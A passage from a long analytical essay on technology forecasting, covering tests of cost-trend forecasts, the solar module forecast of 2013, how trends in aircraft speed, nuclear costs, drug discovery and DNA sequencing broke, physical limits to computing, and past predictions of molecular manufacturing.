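| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | The date | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long leads |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short leads |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worse at long leads |
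| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | Good fit to past data, but large and erratic forecast errors |

The two formulas that forecast poorly, either far ahead or overall, were those of Nordhaus and of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen. Each has an extra parameter, and Nagy and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts to overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits accidents in past data that don't recur.

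They summarise their 37,745 errors by saying that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 2.5% a year. This means that the root error starts at about 0.17 and rises by 0.025 a year, reaching 0.42 after ten years and 0.67 after 20, not that cost forecasts get 2.5% worse each year. Squaring these figures and converting from base-10 logarithms gives typical errors of about 1.5-fold after ten years and 2.8-fold after 20. Technologies differed from one another about ten times as much as the formulas did, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a particular technology has been than from choosing the best formula.

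Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk method. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict. The two methods' forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

The methods agree because cumulative production usually grows so steadily that forecasting from it is nearly the same as forecasting from the date. Adding up many years of output smooths out yearly fluctuations. If production grows about 10% a year, with random variation of ten percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about two points. In their data for styrene, the raw material of polystyrene, yearly growth varied by about nine percentage points for production and by less than one for cumulative production.

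An earlier study by Alberth found Wright's law vastly superior to extrapolating over time, but it measured how far ahead it forecast in doublings of production instead of years. The choice of method also matters if someone plans to change the amount produced, since only the Wright's law forecast would change. When forecasting by calendar date, agreement between the two methods adds little confidence, because they use nearly the same information.

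### Models and experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested past cost forecasts for six energy technologies against the costs observed in 2019. Some forecasts were ranges that experts had given in surveys, and others came from four models that extrapolated from time or from installed capacity. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

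In five of the six cases, though, both the models and the experts forecast costs that were too high. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found that long-range forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Meng and colleagues think that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six technologies are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. The forecasts also looked at most ten years ahead, and Meng and colleagues caution against concluding that models generally do better than experts.

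The experts' main fault was overconfidence. They gave narrower ranges than the models did but were right no more often. In another example, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts in 2020 expected future wind costs to be about 50% lower than experts had predicted five years earlier. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many published projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. Experts can also be too optimistic. For decades, they forecast American nuclear costs at about a third of the actual figure.

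Models have also passed easier tests. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast transistor counts up to 2018. All the later counts fell inside the forecast ranges. But four years covers only about two doublings, so the result tells us little about forecasts that need ten or thirty doublings.

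### The solar forecast of 2013 and its outcome

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of solar module prices that we can now check. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly price changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. With the correction for autocorrelation, they gave modules about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013.

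Their method gives a middle estimate for 2026 of 22 cents in 2013 dollars (0.82 × e^(−1.3)). One standard deviation is a factor of about 2.4, so the 95% range runs from 4 cents to $1.25.

The benchmark export price of a common type of Chinese solar module was 10.9 cents per watt at the end of July 2026, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). US prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2013, so this is about 8 cents in 2013 dollars, a little over a third of the middle estimate. The price is 1.2 standard deviations below that estimate, well inside the range.

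The two prices aren't exactly comparable, because the 2013 figure was an average selling price, while the 2026 figure excludes freight and import duties. Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) also reports that sellers were clearing stock in July, so the 2026 price may have been unusually close to the cost of production or even below it. But even if the 2026 price were doubled to allow for all this, it would still be below the middle estimate.

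The forecast succeeded by its own standard, but its range spanned more than a factor of 30 and included prices well above the 2013 level. It did poorly at predicting when the price would reach a given threshold. The logarithm of the price fell by about 0.18 a year instead of 0.10, so the halving time was less than four years instead of seven. On the 2013 trend, modules would have reached 8 cents in about 2036, but they reached it ten years earlier.

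Wright's law would have made the error larger, even with the correct figure for solar growth. In a later forecast to 2025, Lafond and colleagues assumed that cumulative production would keep growing by 0.32 a year in logarithmic terms, which implied a price decline of 0.12 a year. The world's installed solar capacity grew by only about 0.23 a year from 2015 to 2025. With their estimate of how strongly price responds to production, this slower growth implies a decline of only 0.09 a year, so a forecaster who had known the true growth would have predicted higher module prices than they did.

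Solar electricity was somewhat more expensive in 2025 than forecast, although modules were far cheaper, so the apparent accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on the measure chosen. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They expected electricity from industrial systems to cost about two thirds as much, or 2.3 cents. Dardour and Zamora (2026) give an average of 4.4 cents for new large solar plants in 2025, which is roughly 3 cents after adjusting for inflation. Buyers of electricity also pay for land, labour, wiring and finance, which haven't fallen in cost as fast as modules.

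### What the tests leave out

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, because the data showed no clear fall in cost. The choice was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it relied on each technology's complete record, including years after the forecasts, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The reported errors therefore don't include the risk that a promising technology fails to improve.

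The figure of 13 in 66 is also not a good estimate of that risk, since researchers had mostly collected these records to study falling costs. Lafond and colleagues warn that their own data, taken mainly from the same database, probably have a strong sample bias. Nagy and colleagues also required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excludes products that companies abandoned early.

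Forecasts more than 20 years ahead are almost untested. Farmer and Lafond extended the test to 73 years and found little change, but every forecast more than 34 years ahead came from the milk record. The formula can still be applied to any lead. For transistors 40 years ahead, it gives a standard deviation of only 4.4 years, because it assumes that the drift stays the same.

Some of the 53 trends did change pace, and the measured errors include the effects of those changes. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks were too small or too rare to make forecasting useless. Over a long period, however, a single break can cause a much larger error than the formula allows for. Suppose transistor costs fall by 0.50 a year for ten years and then by 0.25. A threshold that the original trend would have reached in year 20 is then reached in year 30. The formula's standard deviation for a 20-year forecast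 is 2.7 years, so it gives a ten-year delay almost no probability.

These tests all forecast how much cheaper a technology already on sale would get, not when a new capability would first exist. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues for newer technologies with little cost data. They ask experts how complex and customised each component is, then assign a range of learning rates from existing technologies with similar designs. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. All three were already working products, so this was also a test of forecasting costs.

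Even when the learning rate is known, a forecast for a new technology can depend heavily on the structure of the model. *The structure of technological learning* finds this for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Its projections changed materially with assumptions about whether experience in one region, or with one type of electrolyser, lowers costs in other regions or for other types.

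A forecast of a new capability also needs a threshold, and nobody can check that threshold against past data before the capability exists. If a forecaster knows only to within a factor of 1,000 how cheap transistors must become to make a new machine possible, the date is uncertain by almost 14 years, even if the cost follows its trend perfectly. That is about eight times the 1.7-year standard deviation for forecasts of transistor costs ten years ahead.

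## How steady improvement has ended

Lasting changes in the pace of improvement have been common, and the error formula for technology costs doesn't allow for them. Aircraft stopped getting faster, nuclear reactors got more expensive, and drug companies found fewer new drugs per dollar. The cost of DNA sequencing suddenly began falling much faster, and then the decline slowed.

### Aircraft speed

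The US Air Force's 1953 speed curve, which correctly pointed to orbital speed by 1957, was not a plain exponential. The Technium gives the air speed record as 60 km/h in 1905 and 1,215 km/h in 1953, which is 4.3 doublings in 48 years, or one every 11 years. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, another 4.5 doublings. At the same pace, orbital speed would have arrived in about 2003.

The Air Force got the right date, 1957, because its curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic plot. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described the curve in 1961, in an essay reposted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine, 2011). It started with walking and went on to horses, ships, trains, aircraft and rockets, getting steeper with each new kind of vehicle. When Stine extended the curve, the same upward bend led to the absurd prediction that crewed vehicles would reach near-infinite speed by 1982. He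 had no idea how they would do it, but he thought it might happen sooner. His other curves implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun generates.

Aeroplanes soon stopped setting speed records. The rocket-powered X-15 reached about 7,270 km/h in October 1967, the highest speed of any crewed aeroplane, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *October 3, 1967*. An SR-71 spy plane set the jet record of about 3,530 km/h in July 1976, according to Woolen's *Mission Possible*. Nobody has beaten either record. If the jet record had kept doubling every 11 years, it would now be about 82,000 km/h, twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

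Physics had made each increase in speed harder. Doubling the speed of an aircraft quadruples its kinetic energy, and air friction heats its skin. On the X-15's record flight, heat damaged a fairing so badly that a dummy engine fell off. Supersonic airliners were still physically possible. Concorde cruised at about 2,170 km/h for 27 years, but it had problems with noise and cost.

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City to see how residents would react (BNN Bloomberg, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*, 2026). Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. In 1973 the FAA effectively banned civil supersonic flight over American land. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the ban to opinion surveys about noise.

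Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew mostly over the sea. According to British Airways' *Concorde announcement* (2003), the airline's Concordes carried more than 2.5 million passengers, which is about 250 a day. The airline retired its seven aircraft in 2003 because revenue was falling while maintenance costs rose. FlightGlobal reported that the manufacturer forecast maintenance costs £40 million higher than the airlines had expected.

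The ban and the poor economics are hard to separate, because the ban kept the market small and a small fleet is expensive to maintain. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the speed limit with a noise limit, and it aims to finish the rule by mid-2027. That change may show how much the ban mattered. The ban can't be the whole explanation, though, because it applied only to civil aircraft, and military speeds stopped rising too. Missiles and satellites had taken over much of the work that air forces had wanted faster planes for.

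Baird (2013), in *When will the technological singularity occur?*, uses the stalled speed record to argue that nearly every measure of technology is growing linearly or stagnating. Solar modules and transistors are counterexamples. Even airliners, whose top speed barely changed, kept improving through the 1960s in payload multiplied by speed, because airlines mostly wanted to carry more people cheaply.

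### Nuclear power

American nuclear power got more expensive as utilities built more of it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compared the forecast and actual costs of 75 reactors in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*. The figures below are in 2006 dollars and exclude finance charges.

| Construction began | Reactors | Forecast, $ million per megawatt | Actual, $ million per megawatt | Actual as a multiple of forecast |
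|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 0.74 | 2.18 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 0.83 | 2.89 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 1.22 | 3.88 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 1.26 | 4.82 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 1.63 | 4.38 | 2.7 |
| All | 75 | 0.94 | 2.96 | 3.2 |

Between the first group and the 1974–75 group, actual costs doubled about every four years and forecast costs about every eight. Utilities expected reactors to get more expensive, but they kept underestimating by how much. Wright's law was even less accurate, since with a typical 20% cost cut for each doubling in the number of reactors, it predicts that going from 11 to 75 would lower the cost by almost half.

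The improvement in the 1976–77 group is partly an effect of which reactors CBO counted. It included only those finished by 1986, so a reactor begun in 1976 was counted only if it took ten years or less. The projects still under way after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 took an average of 12 years, and their overruns exceeded 250%.

Many people blame safety regulation. Regulators changed their requirements while plants were under construction, which forced builders to redesign and sometimes rebuild. CBO accepts that such changes contributed to the overruns, and notes that in 1989 the regulator created a licensing process that settles more of the requirements before building starts. However, the Three Mile Island accident can't account for the whole rise in costs, because utilities had finished most of the reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 well before it, and these already cost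 twice the forecast.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of data in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* and put more weight on how companies designed and managed the work. "Soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as the supervision of labour, caused over half of the cost rise between 1976 and 1987. Later plants of a given design also cost more than the first, the opposite of what would be expected if builders learned from experience. According to MIT News, the researchers see changes in safety rules as only one of many causes.

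These explanations overlap more than they seem to. If a new rule makes engineers redraw a building halfway through construction, the cost is recorded as design work, scheduling and supervision. A large share for soft costs therefore doesn't show that regulation had a small effect. The finding about repeated designs is harder to explain by poor management alone, because a company should manage the second plant better than the first. Either changing rules or local conditions that forced builders to adapt each copy would explain it.

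According to CBO, two Japanese reactors of the mid-1990s came close to their cost and schedule estimates. But a Finnish project that started at €3 billion was already €700 million over by 2007 and ended at about €11 billion. It entered regular service in 2023.

Forecasts were still too low even when forecasters knew the record. In 2008 CBO assumed that the next American reactors would cost $2.4 million per megawatt, less than the average for the old ones, and used $4.8 million as its high case. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners completed at Vogtle in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion for about 2,200 megawatts. That is far above the high case, even after allowing for inflation and finance charges.

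### Drug discovery

Drug research has become steadily less efficient. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. In total, it had fallen about 80-fold. They called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

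Over the same decades, the tools of drug research improved greatly. Scannell and colleagues estimate that in the 1980s and 1990s new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many candidate molecules a year. Testing those molecules against a protein became about ten times cheaper, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. A forecast of new medicines based on the halvings in these costs would have been wrong even about the direction of change. The steps that improved quickly were evidently not the ones that limited the output of drugs.

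Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes:

1. Old drugs stay on the market and become cheap. A new drug has to beat them, much as a new band would struggle if every Beatles record were free and nobody ever tired of them.
2. Regulators tighten their rules after each safety failure and rarely relax them.
3. Companies kept adding staff and projects because the first to market could earn so much, and some of that spending was wasteful.
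4. Researchers overestimated how well a molecule's effect on one protein predicts its effect on a patient, so they screened huge numbers of molecules against targets that turned out not to matter.

The first cause makes drug development harder even if good molecules are as common as ever, because each success raises the standard for the next drug. It affects some diseases much more than others, because a new pill for high blood pressure must compete with many good ones that cost pennies, while a drug for a disease that has no treatment has no competitors.

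The decline in new drugs per research dollar stopped at around the time Scannell and colleagues described it. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) dates the turn to about 2010. The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved about 24 new drugs a year from 2000 to 2009 and about 47 a year from 2015 to 2024. Research spending by members of PhRMA, the American industry's trade association, also doubled, from about $51 billion in 2010 to about $101 billion in 2022. So drugs per dollar stayed roughly level, or rose somewhat after inflation. If Eroom's law had continued, the figure would have fallen by about 60% in those 12 years.

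Ringel and colleagues attribute the recovery to better knowledge of what causes diseases, partly from human genetics, along with a shift towards rare diseases and more flexible regulators. The shift makes the recovery harder to judge, because the count gives a drug for 2,000 patients the same weight as one for 20 million. Companies can therefore raise the count by moving to rarer diseases.

### DNA sequencing

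The fall in the cost of DNA sequencing has both sped up and slowed down. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government agency, tracked what its sequencing centres spent to read one human genome, including labour, equipment and overheads. The halving times below are calculated from its figures.

| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
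| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 33 months |

Until 2007, DNA sequencing got cheaper at about the pace people expect of computer chips. Sequencing centres then replaced machines that read DNA fragments a few at a time with machines that read millions in parallel, and the cost fell more than 900-fold in four years. Once all the centres had switched, further savings came from refining the new machines, and the cost fell more slowly than it had before the switch.

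For years the field had aimed to sequence a genome for $1,000. In October 2007 the cost was 12.8 halvings above that target, and at 20 months per halving it would have reached the target in early 2029. Four years later it was three halvings above, and at the new pace of five months per halving it would have reached the target at the end of 2012 or the start of 2013. NHGRI's figure for August 2019 was $942. Both forecasts used the most recent halving time, but the first was about ten years too late and the second more than six years too early.

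The slowdown may have come partly from the parallel method running out of easy gains, but one company, Illumina, also dominated the market and had little reason to cut prices. In 2022, as competitors appeared, Illumina advertised a $200 genome and its rival Ultima Genomics advertised a $100 one. Those prices mainly cover the chemicals, so they aren't comparable with NHGRI's $525, but they suggest that weak competition contributed to the slowdown.

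Deregulation and competition have sped up other trends too. The Technium quotes the internet pioneer Larry Roberts, who found that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months from before 1960 until about 1993, and every 12 months after deregulation and the introduction of optical fibre. IBM raised the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year for decades, a rate that kept it comfortably profitable. When smaller rivals began improving faster, IBM ordered an increase of 60% a year, which shortened the doubling time from about three years to a year and a half. A slow, steady trend may therefore reflect a dominant company's convenience more than the limits of engineering.

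### Physical floors

Some limits hold regardless of what companies and governments want. For transistors, the most obvious is the size of atoms. A transistor in TSMC's N2 process occupies a square about 170 silicon atoms wide, so its area could halve about 15 times before it reached the size of a single atom. If a working transistor needs a square ten atoms wide, its area can halve only about eight more times.

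Energy has a floor too. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information must release heat. Before erasure, a memory cell may hold either a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it is in one known state. Halving the number of possible states lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy. At absolute temperature T, that requires a heat of at least

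E = kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit. Bérut and colleagues tested the limit in 2012 by using a laser trap to move a microscopic bead, which could start in either of two positions, into one of them. The heat released came closer to the limit the more slowly they moved the bead.

Nvidia's B200, an AI processor, draws about 1,000 watts and can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 150 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, or 27 halvings. But each operation involves thousands of transistors, which together erase many bits, so the chip is fewer than 27 halvings from the limit.

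An estimate for a single transistor goes as follows:

1. Assume a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁶ farads and a supply of 0.7 volts. Energy per switching event is capacitance times voltage squared, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. This is 17,000 times the Landauer limit, or 14 halvings.
2. The switch also has to be reliable. Random heat motion flips a bit held with energy E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT).
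3. A chip with 10¹¹ transistors, each switching 10⁹ times a second, has about 3 × 10²⁷ switching events a year. To expect no more than one error a year, E must be at least kT ln(3 × 10²⁷), or 63 kT.
4. That is 91 times the Landauer limit, which uses up 6.5 of the 14 halvings and leaves about 7.5.

The assumed capacitance is rough, and long wires need more energy than a single gate, but a more careful calculation gives a similar answer. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) included switching, wiring and leakage, and estimated that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more efficient, which is 7.6 halvings of the energy per computation. If the number of computations per joule keeps doubling every 2.6 years, as one measurement found, those halvings would take about 20 years, and the 27 halvings of the simple comparison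 would take about 70.

### Getting around a floor

Engineers often reply that a limit applies only to the design it was calculated for. Mike Mayberry, then a research executive at Intel, said in Scientific American's *Moore's Law* that the industry had avoided such limits for four decades by modifying its technology every five to seven years. For example, by the early 2000s chipmakers had thinned the silicon dioxide insulator under the transistor's gate to about 1.2 nm, or five atomic layers, and electrons were tunnelling through it. In 2007 Intel switched to a hafnium compound, which avoided the limit because a thicker layer has the same electrical effect.

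Manufacturers can also get around the limit on area, at least for a while, by stacking transistors, which raises density without making any part smaller. Each extra layer still costs money and gives off heat, so stacking doesn't make cost and power fall as they used to.

The Landauer limit is much harder to evade. Sam Fuller of the chipmaker Analog Devices suggested storing bits in the spin of electrons, which would avoid the energy lost in moving charge. But erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy however the bit is stored, so spin could bring chips closer to the limit but not below it. Cooling a chip to a lower temperature T reduces the heat released per erased bit, but even an ideal refrigerator uses enough energy to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at room temperature.

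The one real way around this limit is to compute without erasing information. Landauer's argument applies only to erasure, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything along the way. Such a reversible computer has to keep or undo its intermediate results, which takes extra memory and steps, and it saves energy only if it runs slowly. Nobody has made one that competes with ordinary processors. Any forecast that goes beyond the remaining halvings therefore depends on somebody building a different kind of computer.

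### Which endings people could have foreseen

People who predicted that a specific barrier would stop progress in chips were usually too early. According to The Technium, IBM scientists gave Moore's law ten more years in 1978 and again in 1988, and Moore himself expected it to end at 250 nm, which the industry passed in 1997. They had identified real problems but assumed that nobody would solve them. Dennard and colleagues did better in 1974 by pointing out the leakage that ended their scaling rules about thirty years later. Leakage depends on temperature, which a new material or a finer pattern doesn't change. A barrier from thermodynamics is therefore a more reliable warning than one from a particular material.

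The replacement for a failing method has often been visible years in advance. Intel built its first transistor with a raised fin in 2002, nine years before it was ready for mass production. Parallel DNA sequencers went on sale in 2005, more than two years before NHGRI's costs plunged. In 2007 the cost series did not yet show the coming break, but a visit to a sequencing laboratory would have given a good hint of it. Conversely, if the present method must be replaced within five years and no laboratory has a working successor, the trend will probably slow.

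What customers bought was a sign that the steady increase in aircraft speed was ending. New airliners of the 1960s all had top speeds close to 1,000 km/h, even while military and research aircraft were setting records. By 1964, nine years before the ban on supersonic flight over land, the residents of Oklahoma City had shown that such flights would meet resistance. Records can keep rising for years after ordinary buyers have lost interest, because they reflect what engineers can build once for a customer who doesn't mind the cost.

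Utilities began building reactors in 1974 and 1975 before they knew the final cost of many of those begun around 1970. When a product takes ten years to build, a forecaster learns about a change in the rate of improvement roughly ten years late. Chipmakers introduce a new process every two or three years, so they find out much sooner.

Anyone who divided approvals by spending could see the decline in drug research, but its end surprised even the people who studied it most closely. Scannell and colleagues published their paper two years after the decline ended, when one or two better years still looked like chance.

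Extending a trend to an impossible result shows that the trend must end, but not when. In a 1975 speech, Moore showed how ridiculous extrapolation can be by calculating that if the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips kept getting wider at the same rate, they would be nearly two metres across by 2000. He was right to doubt that result, but nothing in his calculation showed that the discs would stop growing at 300 millimetres.

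## From finer machining to forecasts of atom-by-atom manufacturing

Unlike aircraft speed, which stalled, machining accuracy kept improving until the smoothest surfaces were accurate to about the width of an atom, near the date that an engineer had forecast in 1983. Several people expected molecular manufacturing, which they also called nanotechnology, to arrive at about the same time. It would use machines to build products by putting each atom or molecule in a chosen place. Most of the dates they predicted have passed, so we can check separately whether the size trend continued and whether the technology arrived.

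### Taniguchi's chart

In 1983 the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi plotted the accuracy that machining could achieve against the date, with a separate curve for each of three classes of machining, and extended the curves into the future. *Where Are You on Taniguchi's Chart?* (Production Machining, 2009) and *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision* (Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa, 2019) give different readings of the chart's forecasts for 2020.

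| Class | Typical machines | Level in 2009 (Production Machining) | Forecast for 2020 (Production Machining) | Forecast for 2020 (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Lathes, mills, grinders | Just under 1,000 nm | 100 nm | 200 nm |
| Precision | Jig borers, diamond lathes | 10 nm | About 1 nm | 5 nm |
| Ultraprecision | Finest polishers, ion beams, deposition of atoms | Just under 1 nm | 0.3 nm | 0.3 nm |

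Production Machining seems to have taken its 2009 levels from the curves as well, so they aren't independent measurements.

*Fabrication and uses of Ultra-Precision Surfaces* (Shore) reports that the best machining accuracy improved about a thousandfold in 50 years, from a micrometre to a nanometre. That is about ten halvings, or one every five years. *The Future of Solid-State Electronics* (Keyes, 1992) gives the same halving time for the smallest features on a chip. The two trends are linked, because chipmakers print their patterns using lenses and mirrors made by the finest machining, and their demand for smaller features pays for better optics.

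### What production reached

Zhang and colleagues judged in 2019 that Taniguchi's predictions were very close to the state of the art, especially for ultraprecision machining. The best evidence is the mirrors in extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest layers of current chips. Each mirror needs a shape accurate to about 0.1 nm and a roughness as low as 0.05 nm. These figures are specifications, but chipmakers have used the machines in volume production for years, so the mirrors must come close to meeting them.

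The other two classes look worse. Diamond lathes belong to the precision class, which was forecast in the chart to reach 5 nm or better by 2020. Zhang and colleagues report that diamond cutting achieves a surface roughness below 1 nm but a shape accuracy only somewhat better than 100 nm. The forecast was therefore right if "accuracy" means smoothness, but wrong by a factor of up to 20 if it means shape. A factor of 20 is about four halvings, or 20 years at the old pace. Ordinary factories still work in micrometres. The machine-tool maker Matsuura advertises that its pallets, which hold the workpieces, repeat their position to within 3 micrometres. Repeatability is a different measure from the accuracy of a finished part, but 3 micrometres is far from 100 or 200 nm.

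Even the successful figure doesn't mean that anyone controls individual atoms. A roughness of 0.05 nm is about a quarter of an atom's width, which is possible only because it is an average over a great many atoms. Shore describes how opticians measure the surface with a laser, map its errors, and sweep a beam of ions across it, holding the beam longer over the high spots. The ions knock atoms out at random, so the operator can control how many atoms leave each region on average, but not which ones.

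### One atom per bit

In 1988, Keyes, a researcher at IBM, extrapolated two other measures, the number of atoms a device uses to store one bit and the energy a computer uses for each logic operation. Both had fallen exponentially for decades. On his curves, by about 2020 a bit would need only one atom and an operation would use roughly kT, about the energy of a single particle's random heat motion.

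The first of these arrived on time in the laboratory, where IBM researchers stored a bit in the magnetism of a single holmium atom in 2017, at a temperature close to absolute zero. Factories are still far from one atom per bit. The memory cell in TSMC's newest process covers 17,500 square nanometres, which at nine silicon atoms per square nanometre is about 160,000 atoms in a single layer. The energy forecast also failed. Switching a transistor takes about 12,000 kT by the rough estimate in the previous section, nearly 14 halvings above Keyes's end point.

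A later projection did no better. In 2000, an article in Physics Today projected that by 2010 only eight electrons would turn a transistor on or off, down from about 1,000 at the time. This required the number to halve every 17 months. With the same assumed capacitance and voltage as in the energy estimate, a transistor today still needs around 440 electrons. The article did identify one reason for the shortfall, which is that with so few electrons, chance variations would make it hard to tell a zero from a one.

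### The dates people gave

Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise molecular manufacturing, used such curves in *Wired* in 1993. "Trends in miniaturization point to remarkable results around 2015," he wrote, in a passage included in Elon University's database of predictions. He expected devices to shrink to the size of molecules and their switching energy to fall to the scale of molecular vibrations.

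Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist then at Xerox, gave a similar date in MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997). He argued that logic elements had been getting smaller and cheaper for 50 years, and that lithography could not keep up the pace after another decade or so. For computing to stay "on schedule", the industry would need molecular manufacturing "by about 2010 or 2020". But he called "I don't know" the scientifically correct answer, and warned that a trend might make the date look fixed when it depended on how much work people did.

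Others were more confident. Treder (2006), in *Predicting the Future*, repeated the estimate of his organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology: "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020". A blog post, *rupturing nanotech rapture* (2014), reports that futurists predicted a date around 2025. In *Transcending Moore's Law with Molecular Electronics and Nanotechnology*, the investor Steve Jurvetson used a hundred-year trend in computing power instead of transistor counts. The trend spanned several technologies, and he placed molecular electronics next.

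Forecasters got the dates near 2015 from atoms per bit and energy per operation, which were falling faster than the width of lines on chips. At Keyes's five years per halving, line width would need 15.6 halvings, or 78 years, to shrink from the Intel 4004's lines to 0.2 nm, which gives a date of 2049. The choice of measure moved the date by about 30 years, even though all the measures seemed to show "miniaturisation".

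Merkle's argument also has a gap that a better curve would not have filled. He showed that the trend would need a new manufacturing method to continue, but an industry that needs a method may fail to get it, find another one, or let the trend slow. Chipmakers instead extended lithography with shorter wavelengths and accepted smaller gains.

### Drexler's argument from physical law

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler based his main case for molecular manufacturing on reasoning from physics and chemistry about what machines could exist, rather than on a trend. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2015) summarised, he described *Nanosystems* as the more conservative book, an argument that a limited range of manufacturing systems is feasible in principle.

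Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) traces his route to such systems:

1. Living cells already contain molecular machines. Ribosomes, for example, join amino acids in a specified order to make proteins, and some proteins work as motors, pumps or cables.
2. Engineers could learn to design new proteins and use them to build simple machines that work in water.
3. Those machines could build a second generation out of stiffer materials that don't need water.
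4. Stiff machines could then hold reactive molecules against chosen sites and build up products piece by piece.

*Nanosystems* supports the last step with calculations about whether heat, friction and other effects would prevent it. Heat, for instance, makes the tip of a tiny robot arm wobble. If the arm has stiffness s, the standard deviation of the tip's position along one direction is

σ = √(kT/s)

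At room temperature and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nm. The hydrogen atoms on one common diamond surface are about 0.25 nm apart, so the tip would have to stray by about 0.125 nm, or six standard deviations, to end up closer to the wrong atom. That happens roughly once in a billion tries. With a quarter of the stiffness, σ doubles and the error happens about once in 500 tries. Designers of such arms want to make them from diamond because it is so stiff.

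A calculation like this can show that heat doesn't rule the machine out, but not when anyone will build the arm, what it will cost, or whether there is a route to it from present tools. Extrapolation produces a date without showing that anything in particular will be possible on that date. Even if physics permits a machine and a curve reaches the size of its parts in 2015, someone still has to find a way to make it.

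Drexler was aware of the difference. In a conference abstract, *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, he wrote that people base their ideas about future technology partly on extrapolated trends, partly on a tacit assumption that things will stay the same, and partly on the goals of established researchers. None of these is a calculation of what is physically possible. He still used trends when a magazine asked him for a date.

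### Why small features don't add up to an assembler

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 how finer machining might lead to atomic assembly. An operator would use a pair of robot hands to make another pair a quarter of the size, use those to make a still smaller pair at the same ratio, and so on. Merkle's proposed molecular arm is about a ten-millionth as big as an ordinary robot arm, so reaching its size would take about 12 rounds. If industry had followed this plan, Taniguchi's chart would have measured progress towards an assembler, because each generation of tools would have been smaller machines that could make things. In practice, the machines that produce the finest surfaces and chips are very large. Their products got smaller and smoother, but those products didn't become tools for making the next generation.

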